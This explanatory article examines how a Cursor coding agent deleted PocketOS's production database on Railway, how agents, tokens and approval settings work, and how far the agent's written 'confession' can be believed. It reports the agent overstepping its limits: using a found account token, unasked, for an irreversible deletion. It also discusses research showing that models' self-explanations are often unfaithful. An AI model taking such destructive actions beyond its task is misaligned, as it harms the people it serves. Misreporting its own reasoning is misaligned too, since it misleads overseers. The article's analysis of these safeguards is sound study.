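# The PocketOS database deletion by an AI coding agent, and human review of AI-written code

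## How AI coding agents reach a live system, and where people can check them

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command did it in nine seconds. The company that hosted the database later recovered the data. In May, news reports cited the deletion alongside statements by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google that AI now writes most code while people stay responsible for it or approve it. The deletion thus became an argument for human review of AI-written code. The strength of that argument depends on how an agent's work reaches a live system. An agent can write code that a person can read before it goes live, or it can send a command that takes effect immediately.

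### The agent and its loop

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, write code and run commands, one after another, until it has finished a task. PocketOS was using one called Cursor; Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are other examples. Older AI tools for programmers suggested the next line of code, which the programmer accepted or ignored. An agent is given a whole task in plain language and works across many files to complete it. Cursor's *What are coding agents?* lists three parts: the model; the tools, which let it search and edit files, browse the web or run commands in a terminal; and the harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and turns its output into actions.

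A language model on its own only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions. Michael Bolin of OpenAI describes how the company's harness does this in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool requests. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Cursor sets no limit on the number. The user may see only the final message, after every command has run.

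The standing instructions, often called the system prompt, may include a rule such as "ask before deleting anything". The rule affects what the model is likely to write, but it does not stop the harness from running a command that breaks it. A sandbox, which is a software barrier around the commands, can stop some of them, for example by blocking writes outside the project folder or contact with unfamiliar servers. But the sandbox in Codex surrounds only the built-in command tool, and any tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

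### Production, staging and the keys to both

Software that customers use runs in production, the live system with its real data. Developers usually keep a second copy, staging, where they can break things without affecting customers. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, gives every project a production environment from the start and lets the customer add others. According to Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, each environment has its own private network, passwords and databases. Each also has its own volumes, the units of disk storage that hold a service's persistent data, as described in Railway's *Using Volumes*. A test program in staging therefore can't find the production database over the private network.

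This applies to programs running inside the environments, but the customer who owns the account can still act on every environment, and so can any program that holds the customer's credentials. Such a program uses an API, an interface that accepts commands from other software. Railway's *Public API* is the same one its own dashboard uses. Each request carries an API token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it send commands.

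A token's scope is what it permits. On Railway, a project token works in one environment of one project, a workspace token covers everything in one team's workspace, and an account token can do anything its owner can do on the service. A project token for staging therefore does not work in production, while an account token works in both.

Developers often keep tokens and passwords in ordinary files on their computers, where an agent with file access can read them. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that makes its agent ask before reading anything outside the project folder. By default, the agent still reads those files without asking, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

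### Deleting old bookings by pull request

Take an invented case. A tennis club runs its court bookings on a website, the calendar has become slow, and the club's developer asks an agent to delete all bookings from before 2021. The agent writes a one-line instruction for the database:

`DELETE FROM bookings WHERE date > '2021-01-01'`

The comparison sign points the wrong way. This line keeps the old bookings and deletes everything since, including next Saturday's.

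Suppose first that the agent does the job by changing the code. It puts the line in a script that will run when the next version of the site goes live, and it opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines to anyone with access to the code. The database has not changed yet. The developer could have watched the agent work and interrupted it, and can now read the script and close the proposal.

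The automated tests come next. These are small programs that check whether the site still works. On GitHub, the service where many teams keep their code, tests don't start automatically by default when GitHub's own agent, Copilot, changes a pull request. Someone has to click a button to allow them, because test runs can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the changes before clicking. Administrators can switch the wait off, an option GitHub introduced with *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) because waiting slows the work down. A test that only checks whether the calendar page loads would miss the wrong sign in the script, but one that counts the recent bookings before and after the script runs would catch it.

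If the club follows Railway's advice and sends changes through staging first, people can also check a test site where the script has already run. Anyone who opens its calendar can see that this year's bookings are gone, but only if someone added bookings there before the script ran, because Railway's tool for keeping staging and production alike copies the configuration but not the data.

Then a colleague reviews the pull request. The reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, and administrators can require approval before a change is merged into the main codebase. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes this requirement as a way to reduce accidental merges. For Copilot's pull requests, approval from the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count towards the requirement. Someone else has to approve, so a club with only one developer would have to find a second.

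Merging may be the last step a person takes before code reaches production. In the setup Railway recommends, merging into the main branch automatically deploys the new version to production, where the script runs and deletes the bookings. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes rules that let a team add an approval step before deployment. The team can name up to six people or groups, one of whom must approve each deployment. It can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it, and impose a delay of between one minute and 30 days. The deployment job cannot access the passwords stored for production until the deployment is approved. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team has forbidden it, and on the cheaper plans the approval requirement and the delay are available only for public code.

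So the club has had perhaps half a dozen chances to notice a wrong character, but it can still miss all of them if the tests check too little and the reviewer is in a hurry.

### The same deletion as a direct command

Now suppose the agent finds the production database password in a settings file on the developer's laptop. It connects and runs the line itself, without a pull request, a staging site or a colleague's review, and the recent bookings are deleted before the agent reports back.

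With the right credentials, one line typed into the command tool of Railway, a hosting company, deletes an entire volume rather than a single table of bookings. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written after the PocketOS incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that when a sender proves its identity and calls an operation, the company's API runs it. Automated deployment scripts depend on this because nobody is at a keyboard to confirm the operation. The API treats a valid request from an agent the same way.

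A person can still step in, mostly before or after the agent runs the command. Beforehand, whoever creates a token chooses its scope, and whoever sets up the laptop decides which passwords the agent can reach. They may make these decisions months before they matter, and may not have an agent in mind.

When an agent tries to run a command, the only human check is command approval, a prompt asking the user to allow or refuse that one action. Whether the prompt appears depends on the settings. Cursor now offers three modes for agents on a user's own machine. "Run Everything" runs all actions without asking. "Allowlist" runs actions the user has listed in advance, and can also run other commands in a sandbox without asking. "Auto-review", the recommended default since 29 May 2026, also runs listed actions immediately and runs other terminal commands in a sandbox where it can. For the remaining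 actions, a classifier, which is a small separate AI model, judges whether each should run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach, and the user gets a prompt if the agent persists. Cursor warns that the classifier wrongly allows some actions and wrongly blocks others.

These settings took their present form after the PocketOS deletion. A week before Auto-review became the default, Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users. They can get the same effect with an empty allowlist. Agents that run on Cursor's cloud machines never ask for approval.

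Cursor also has a protection that can stop its agent from deleting files without permission, but it is meant for files and for commands that delete them, such as `rm`. Deleting rows in a database on someone else's server involves neither. Cursor's checkpoints, the snapshots that let a user undo an agent's edits, also cover only the codebase's files, so they could not restore the tennis club's bookings.

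After a delete command runs, recovery depends on backups and on whether the service uses soft deletion, which keeps the data for a set period so the customer can undo the deletion. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but the same deletion through the API was immediate and final. According to Abdelwahab, the API now allows 48 hours as well.

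The difference between the two routes depends partly on how a service is built. Railway's dashboard can hold changes to a customer's servers and databases in a list until someone looks them over and presses "deploy", which gives a direct action something close to a pull request. Code can also reach production with no more human attention than a command would, if an agent is allowed to merge its own changes and every merge deploys automatically.

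### Reading, approving and being accountable

A "human in the loop" can mean any of three things, and the tennis club can have one without the others.

Reading the code means going through the changed lines and working out what they will do. It is the only one of the three that can reveal a backward comparison sign. It leaves little trace, since a colleague can study the script and leave a comment without accepting or refusing the change. How much a reader can learn also depends on the material. The script's condition is visible in the code, but a request to delete a volume through Railway's API identifies the disk by a string of letters and digits, so a person can read all of it and still not know whether the disk belongs to staging or to production.

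Software records an approval and can then let a change proceed, but the approval does not prove that anyone has read the change. One team at Google Cloud found that its developers began clicking "Approve" by reflex when agents sent them a constant stream of small requests. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an AI reviewer's approval can also count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain parts of the code. A club that switched it on could truthfully report that every change had passed review, even if no human had opened the script.

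Being accountable means answering for the result. At the club, that would include explaining what happened, rebuilding the calendar and dealing with members who turn up for the same court. This probably falls to the club's manager, who has never seen a pull request. Knowing this may lead the manager to insist on careful reviews beforehand, so accountability can prevent harm, but it doesn't change what the command does once it runs. GitHub's rule for Copilot's pull requests can spread the roles further, since one developer asks for the change, a second approves it, and the manager apologises to the members.

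## What happened at PocketOS, according to its founder and its hosting company

Almost everything public about the deletion comes from two interested parties. Crane posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on Saturday 25 April 2026, while the database was still missing. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account the following Tuesday, after Railway had recovered the database. Both quote the same command and report that the agent found a token in a file and used it, unasked, to delete a production volume. Neither account includes the agent's session log, so Crane's is the only source for what the agent did before that command.

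The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on the Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he calls 23 April the day before it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also uses the 24th. Some news reports are wrong by a day. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident. Others give "Friday 25 April", although the 25th was a Saturday.

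### From Friday afternoon to Sunday night

Rental businesses use PocketOS for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Some have subscribed for five years and, according to Crane, cannot operate without it. On the Friday, PocketOS was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details one program presented did not match those another expected.

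The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. Crane doesn't explain how that was supposed to help, but developers can sometimes clear a login problem in a test database by wiping the disk and starting again, because many databases store their users and passwords on the same disk as the data. In staging, this erases some test data. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it didn't check with anyone first.

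The agent needed a token that would let it delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a service. The agent used the token in a single request to Railway's API. By Crane's account, the production database and the volume's backups were gone nine seconds later.

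Crane writes that within ten minutes he had alerted Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, and Abdelwahab in public posts on X. He quotes Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but doesn't say when it came. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Restoring it got the software running again, but with a large gap in its records.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Every reservation made in the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payments company. Stripe was also still charging businesses that had joined PocketOS during those three months, even though their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that problem to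 take weeks to sort out.

He published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything. He suspected that it could not, or that it was improvising a recovery procedure. He also complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, which seems inconsistent with the reply he quotes earlier in the post. The post had 6.8 million views by the end of the month, according to Leib.

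PocketOS recovered its data on Sunday. Crane announced that Cooper had told him in a private message. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows the announcement dated Monday 27 April, which fits a post sent late on Sunday in the United States. Cooper told ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a recovery time of two days, which is compatible with Cooper's account because it includes the wait before he and Crane connected.

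By Cooper's figures, PocketOS went about two days without its data, though the repair took half an hour. Neither side has explained the delay well. Crane later told Leib that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but Crane had earlier said he tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview from that spring, Cooper said Railway had 35 people for three million users. With so few staff, the company may not have dealt with a message sent on a Friday afternoon right away.

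Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS recovered all its data, and nothing in Crane's announcement suggests that any was missing. Abdelwahab doesn't say what happened to any bookings that customers had entered into the three-month-old copy before the recovery. Computing also reports a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and his customers were already working from the old backup when he posted.

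### The request, piece by piece

The command that deleted the database fits on three short lines and begins with `curl -X POST`. Curl is a program that sends requests to web addresses, and POST marks a request that carries data. The address of Railway's API comes next. This API uses GraphQL, in which every request goes to the same address and the body of the message specifies the operation. In many other APIs, a deletion request starts with the word DELETE. Here the opening is the same as in the harmless example in Railway's documentation, which fetches the user's own name and email address.

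The next piece, `Authorization: Bearer [token]`, carries the token. Railway uses this label for account and workspace tokens, and `Project-Access-Token` for tokens that work in only one environment. The published command therefore appears to use one of the broader tokens, which agrees with what Abdelwahab reports.

The operation comes last:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In GraphQL, a query is a request to read something, and a mutation is a request to change something. The change here is `volumeDelete`, and the string in quotation marks, which Crane shortened, identifies the volume. The command contains neither the word "production" nor the word "staging".

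The identifier may have covered both the staging and production disks. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in one environment. The agent's request contained a volume identifier but no environment. If staging and production shared that identifier, a request meant for the staging disk could have reached the production disk too. The agent's written explanation supports this account, though such explanations are weak evidence. The agent may instead have picked the identifier of a separate production volume by mistake. Neither Crane's account nor Abdelwahab's establishes which happened.

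The token was valid and its owner had the right to delete the volume, so the API ran the request immediately. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told the user sungkhum that the agent had called the version of the delete operation that lacked the dashboard's 48-hour waiting period.

Cooper and Abdelwahab both call this a "legacy" endpoint, an old entry point that Railway had kept running. A developer could hardly have known that, because ten days before the deletion, Railway's public instructions presented deleting a volume through the API as an ordinary example, between renaming a volume and listing its backups, though they warned that this would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

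### The same mistake eleven days earlier

Another Railway customer had already lost a production database this way. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported that the database program Postgres would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. To clear the conflict, antjanlaban used `volumeDelete` at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April and deleted the volume that held the production data. The customer asked Railway for anything it might have, even a raw snapshot of the disk.

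A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the warning in the documentation. The 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard, for which Railway would email the customer a link to restore the volume. The employee didn't mention any other copy. The customer didn't post again in the thread, and a bot later marked it as solved for inactivity.

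Railway's staff therefore knew before 24 April that one API request could destroy a production database, and they had told a customer that this was how the service worked. Cooper's astonishment seems odd given this, but he may have been thinking of a different product. His reply to Crane also mentioned "evals", tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab writes that Railway runs such tests on its own AI agent, which has to show the user destructive changes before they take effect. Those tests did not apply to Cursor, the agent PocketOS used.

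Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who never set up backups of their own. If so, it is unclear why the employee did not offer to look for one on 13 April. In this thread, antjanlaban got only a sentence from the manual, but may have received more help in a duplicate thread where the employee also replied. PocketOS, by contrast, got its data back after a post that spread across X.

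### Whether Crane could have used a narrower token

Crane and Railway disagree most directly about tokens. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is therefore "effectively root" (root is an account with unlimited powers). Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: account tokens, workspace tokens, project tokens and OAuth, a login method in which a user grants an outside app selected permissions. PocketOS's token was an account token, the level with the widest access.

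Railway's documentation already listed all of these levels in January 2026, so Railway did not invent them for its defence, and Crane was wrong about environments. About two years before the deletion, a customer, pascal, asked in *API key with restricted scope?* whether a key could be restricted to one project or environment, and learned that project keys work with the API.

Crane was right that customers could not limit a token to particular operations. No token they could create in the dashboard allowed its holder to change a domain but not delete a volume. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software going wrong, went through the steps of creating a project token to check Crane's claims, and concluded that even this narrowest kind can do anything inside its one environment. A project token for managing production domains could therefore also have deleted the production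 volume, though one for staging could not.

Crane also complained that Railway gave no warning when he created the token, and Railway largely agrees. Abdelwahab admits that the page did not make it obvious which level to choose, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the job needed. The Daily WTF found no prominent warning and no step for choosing permissions, because the level depends on where in the dashboard a person creates the token. In the account settings, as Railway now describes them, the menu option "No workspace" sounds like the narrowest choice but gives the token the broadest access, covering everything the user can reach.

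Other customers had also been confused about tokens. Before the deletion, a customer called jjao was stuck because a workspace token did not reach the resources they needed, as described in the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*. A reply recommended an account token, which has wider access, and that solved the problem. jjao then wrote that they had thought only project and account tokens existed.

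### Lost backups or hidden ones

According to Crane, the backups were destroyed along with the database because Railway stores them in the same volume as the data. He quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He does not consider a copy that is deleted with the original to be a backup.

Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which the API request caused a cascading delete, where removing one record also removes the records that depend on it. This made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. On this account, the list of backups vanished but the data survived. Railway also had disaster backups, stored elsewhere in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy his colleagues used for PocketOS, but a later reply on the support forum calls it a snapshot.

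Whether the backups were deleted or only hidden made no practical difference to Crane that Saturday, since he could restore nothing newer than three months old without Railway's help. Railway's other statements also fit his version better than the phrase "look unavailable" suggests. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, started by document8n, a reply on Railway's behalf announced work on separating backups from volumes "so a deletion can't take them with it". There would be less need for that work if the deletion had only hidden the backups.

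It is less clear whether the backups were physically stored inside the volume, and a writer at The Daily WTF doubts that they were. Railway's *Backups* describes them as incremental and copy-on-write. A copy-on-write backup shares unchanged data with the volume and takes up new space only as the two diverge, so Railway charges only for data unique to the backup. Such a backup is quick and cheap to make and lets a customer go back to yesterday's version, but it is not an independent copy, so Crane's word "snapshot" is fair. He also suspected that Railway had no other copy, which proved wrong the next day.

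### What Railway changed

By the time Abdelwahab wrote, four days after the deletion, Railway had given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced this to all customers on 1 May and gave the agent's deletion as the reason. The company also delayed the removal of a volume's backups so that they would no longer disappear from the dashboard immediately.

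The delay applies even when customers are sure they want to delete a volume. In August, a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that every attempt to delete a volume seemed to succeed, but the volume remained. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window, which neither the customer nor Railway's staff could shorten.

Tokens have changed much less. Abdelwahab promised another look at how customers create them, and by August Railway was advising developers to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". But the documentation in December 2026 lists the same token types as in January, and tokens made in the dashboard still can't be limited to particular operations. The December documentation also still includes the warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Either Railway hasn't finished separating backups from volumes or nobody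 has updated the page.

After the deletion, Railway mentioned a product that, as first released, would not have affected it. On the Monday, Cooper wrote on X that the company had been working on a product called "Guardrails", which he thought topical. Railway's list of releases dates Guardrails to 3 April, three weeks before the agent deleted the volume. According to Abdelwahab, it then offered two restrictions: administrators could stop other team members from generating public web addresses and from opening TCP proxies, a kind of public network connection.

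Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's server for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way to connect AI tools to outside services. Crane had attacked this product at length because Railway was promoting it to users of coding agents the day before his database disappeared, and he believed it relied on the same unlimited tokens. According to Abdelwahab, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the login leaves no long-lived token on the disk. He adds that an agent cannot "go rogue" there because it has only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent could still do damage if one of those tools allowed it. PocketOS's agent deleted the database without using the MCP server, by sending the request from a command line with a token it had found.

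A few weeks after the recovery, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost the bookings, customer list and financial records of a children's education business when a command run inside the database deleted a group of tables and everything that depended on them. The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that Railway could restore a deleted volume, but this volume was intact and the database had run the command correctly. Railway could not reverse individual commands without backups that the customer had made or scheduled.

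The tennis club's deleted bookings would also fall on the wrong side of that line. On 15 May Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which returns a database to its state at a chosen earlier moment and so suits this kind of loss better.

### The argument over blame

Crane blames the deletion on failures by Cursor, by Railway and in backup design, and does not list his own company. He considers Railway's failure arguably worse than Cursor's, because Railway's design exposed every customer who kept production data there.

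Crane bases his argument against Cursor on its marketing. The company advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, and it advised developers to require human approval for sensitive operations. PocketOS had also written safety rules for the agent into its project settings. Anticipating the objection that he should have used a better model, Crane said he was paying for the best one on sale. He concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that services have to enforce the limits themselves, in the tokens they issue and in the code that carries out a deletion. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a text message to a person. He also wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they can recover a customer's data.

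In the French site Numerama's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), Baba Aissa (2026) reported that online opinion had gone against Crane. Computing also found that many users on X blamed PocketOS. Readers commenting on Tom's Hardware's first report, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), were more divided. One told Crane that he was responsible for his own data and backups. Another blamed PocketOS first but still found it absurd that a single request could erase a database and its backups together.

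The most detailed criticism is the article on The Daily WTF. It accepts that Railway's tokens should have narrower permissions and that deleting backups along with a volume is a terrible idea. But it holds PocketOS responsible for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it, and for not reading the documentation for something as important as backups. It also criticises PocketOS for keeping both its live data and its recent backups with one provider. The author reasons that the three-month-old copy must have come from outside Railway's volume backups, which would mean PocketOS had once kept independent copies and then stopped.

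The article is also sceptical about confirmations. It argues that few cloud providers build them into their APIs because a program with the right credentials has already shown that its owner intends the request. This is a reasonable description of how APIs work, but it leaves out Railway's remedy, a 48-hour delay that lets the owner undo a deletion without requiring confirmation beforehand.

Two of the article's points go further than the evidence. It says PocketOS kept the token in its source code, but Crane mentions only an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab a token stored on the user's machine. It also suggests that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts, which may be true, but Crane doesn't say which approval setting he was using or whether a prompt appeared. The forum user document8n had heard that Cursor was in its read-only "plan mode" at the time, which Crane doesn't claim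 either. Cursor's settings at the time are the most important missing fact for judging its share of the blame. The case against Cursor is much weaker if the agent ran the command without asking because PocketOS had told it not to ask than if it ran the command despite a setting that should have stopped it.

The available facts support much of both cases. PocketOS stored a token whose permissions nobody had checked, and had no recent copy of its customers' data outside Railway. Railway made deletion irreversible through one interface and reversible through another, and its token page encouraged the widest access. A customer could have discovered both problems by reading the documentation closely. Railway had less excuse for leaving the irreversible deletion in place, since its support staff had explained the danger to a customer eleven days before.

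Expecting customers to keep an outside copy is fair, though not every customer agrees. When forum users advised document8n to send backups to a second provider, document8n replied that having to "backup my backend provider" seemed excessive. In the same thread, Railway still recommended an off-site copy of anything important.

Crane responds to the charge of carelessness by saying he would never have stored the token had he understood what it could do. He told Leib on 28 April, "I thought we were protected". He said he would go on using AI every day, but worried that people had built their tools for a human in the loop and were now using them without one. On Saturday he was appalled by Railway and advised others to reconsider using it, but when he announced the recovery he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve it. However, an update to The Daily WTF's article,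 added after the recovery, describes him as still treating the deletion as Railway's problem rather than his own.

Cursor and Anthropic stayed out of the argument, at least in its first week. ABC News asked both for comment but printed no reply, and Tom's Hardware said it had seen no statement from either. Crane had promised a separate article on how far the model was responsible, rather than the products built around it. He also wrote on the Saturday that he had contacted lawyers, but the reports by ABC News, Tom's Hardware and Computing mention no lawsuit. After the recovery, Cooper told ABC News that Railway was working with Crane to improve its platform.

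## The agent's written explanation, and how far it can be believed

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. He published the reply and called it a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the reply. The reply is fluent and contrite, and most accounts of why the agent deleted the volume seem to be based on it. But the model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that assumed the model had a reason.

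### What the agent wrote

The agent began its reply with a rule in capital letters, an obscene version of "never guess", and wrote that it had broken this rule. It said it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", without checking whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier or reading Railway's documentation. It then quoted a second rule, which forbids destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. It added that Crane had never asked for a deletion and that it should have consulted him or found a safer solution. It ended with a list of its faults.

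The agent quotes only two safety rules in its explanation, although Crane writes that it lists the rules it was given and admits to violating every one. Its closing list describes what it did wrong but quotes no other rules. The second rule's examples are commands that can overwrite or discard someone's work in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. A request to Railway to delete a disk is not a git command, so the agent did not break this rule as written. The agent argues that deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule mentions, which is a fair reading of the rule's spirit.

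PocketOS may also have had a broader rule. Crane later went through his project rules on camera for ServiceNow, a business software company. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* reports that the rules included the "never guess" line and a direct prohibition on running destructive commands without a request from the user. If that prohibition was a general rule, the agent broke it, and it is odd that the agent quoted the git rule in its reply instead. But ServiceNow may have been paraphrasing the git rule.

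### Which of its claims can be checked

Some of the reply can be verified without relying on the agent. Railway confirms that it received the request and deleted the volume. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but Railway's systems received only the request, not the conversation in Cursor. The main evidence for that claim is Crane's account, which nobody has contradicted.

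Other claims are about what the agent did before it sent the request, and only the full session log could confirm them. The log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, though the model might have known some of it from training. If the log included the standing instructions, it would also show which rules the model had received. Crane says only that the rules in the reply are "consistent with" Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules.

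The log could also show where the agent got the volume's identifier, which would help establish whether staging and production shared it. The agent wrote only that it hadn't checked this, though its reply is easily misread as confirming that they did. It wrote the reply after the production database was gone, when anyone who knew that a staging fix had destroyed a live database might naturally guess that the identifier was shared.

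Crane has shown at least part of the log. A post on ServiceNow's forum, *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, describes a video in which he walks through "the actual Cursor session log". ServiceNow's article prints none of the log's text, and no complete transcript appears to have been published. Even an exported copy might be incomplete. A user found in *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor* that the saved files recorded what the agent had sent to its tools but not what the tools returned. Another user reported in *Transcripts no longer exported in full* that exported chats left out the commands the agent had run, although the chat window still showed them.

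A log cannot show whether claims about motive, such as "I guessed" or "I decided to do it on my own", are true. It might contain a statement the model wrote before the request that the volume belonged to staging. That would be better evidence than the reply, because the model would have written it without knowing the outcome, but it would still be the model's own description of what it was doing.

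The motive may look better supported than it is, because several people repeat it. Crane writes that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to "fix" the problem. The agent's reply uses nearly the same words, with the same quotation marks around "fix", and Crane had read it before he wrote his post. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but gives no separate evidence. Futurism warned early on that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

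### How a model explains something it has already done

If Crane asked his question in the original session, the model received it along with whatever that session still held, such as the rules, the commands and their results, and generated a reply to fit. Another model, or a person, could have read the same material and written much the same reply, quoting the rule against guessing and expressing regret for the deletion.

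If Crane asked in a new session, the model had even less information, perhaps only the project rules and what he told it. ServiceNow's interviewer asked him on camera whether it was the same session or a new one, but the company's written article doesn't include the answer.

The wording of the question also affects the answer, and Crane hasn't published what he asked. A model asked "Why did you do that?" is likely to give a reason whether or not it can identify one, and if the question is angry, it is likely to apologize. Live Science notes that earlier studies found AI agents to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user. The reply's contrite tone is therefore poor evidence that its contents are true.

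Programmers argued about this on Hacker News in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, which Crane had posted as jeremyccrane. One commenter, pierrekin, argued that a model has no access to what it was thinking at the time, beyond any reasoning it wrote down, and can only create reasons afterwards. Others replied that people do this too, citing Roger Sperry's experiments, in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up justifications for their behaviour. Another commenter objected to drawing conclusions about healthy brains from damaged ones. The comparison gives little reason to trust the agent's reply, since a careful investigator would check a person's account against the records too.

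### Experiments on models' explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. Telling the two apart is hard because nobody can directly observe a model's full decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as indirect measures whose conclusions can differ between tasks and models.

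One way around this is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they could infer that the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39%. The test used quiz questions and older models, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any reasoning in PocketOS's log.

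In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested how a model explains its own output after the fact. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the internal activity associated with bread earlier in the model's processing, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it.

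This result suggests that pierrekin's "no access" is too strong, because the model was drawing on something in its earlier internal state. But the model also explained a choice that the researcher had made for it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time. When a commenter in jeremyccrane's thread cited this research to defend models' self-knowledge, another replied with Anthropic's caveat that "most of the time models fail to demonstrate introspection".

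Wording can also change a model's self-report. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a model's statements about its own state, such as "I'm uncertain", shifted when a situation was described differently, even though the underlying state stayed the same. The wording of Crane's unpublished question could have had a similar effect on the agent's explanation.

Some evidence does support believing a model's explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered versions of the question. For every model tested, the predictions were better with the explanations than without them. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This would be unlikely if the explanations had nothing to do with the models' behaviour.

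About two thirds of the wrong guesses stayed wrong, though, and some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma about whether a car should swerve, a model acted against its explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier version of the model PocketOS was using, gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the researchers found no clear trend with size among commercial models. So Crane's point that he was paying for the best model on sale is little reason to trust its explanation.

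It is unclear how far these findings apply to coding agents. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' self-explanations, which would weaken both the encouraging and the discouraging results. Researchers could also ask the same question many times with small changes, whereas Crane had one deletion and one reply.

### Using the explanation as a lead

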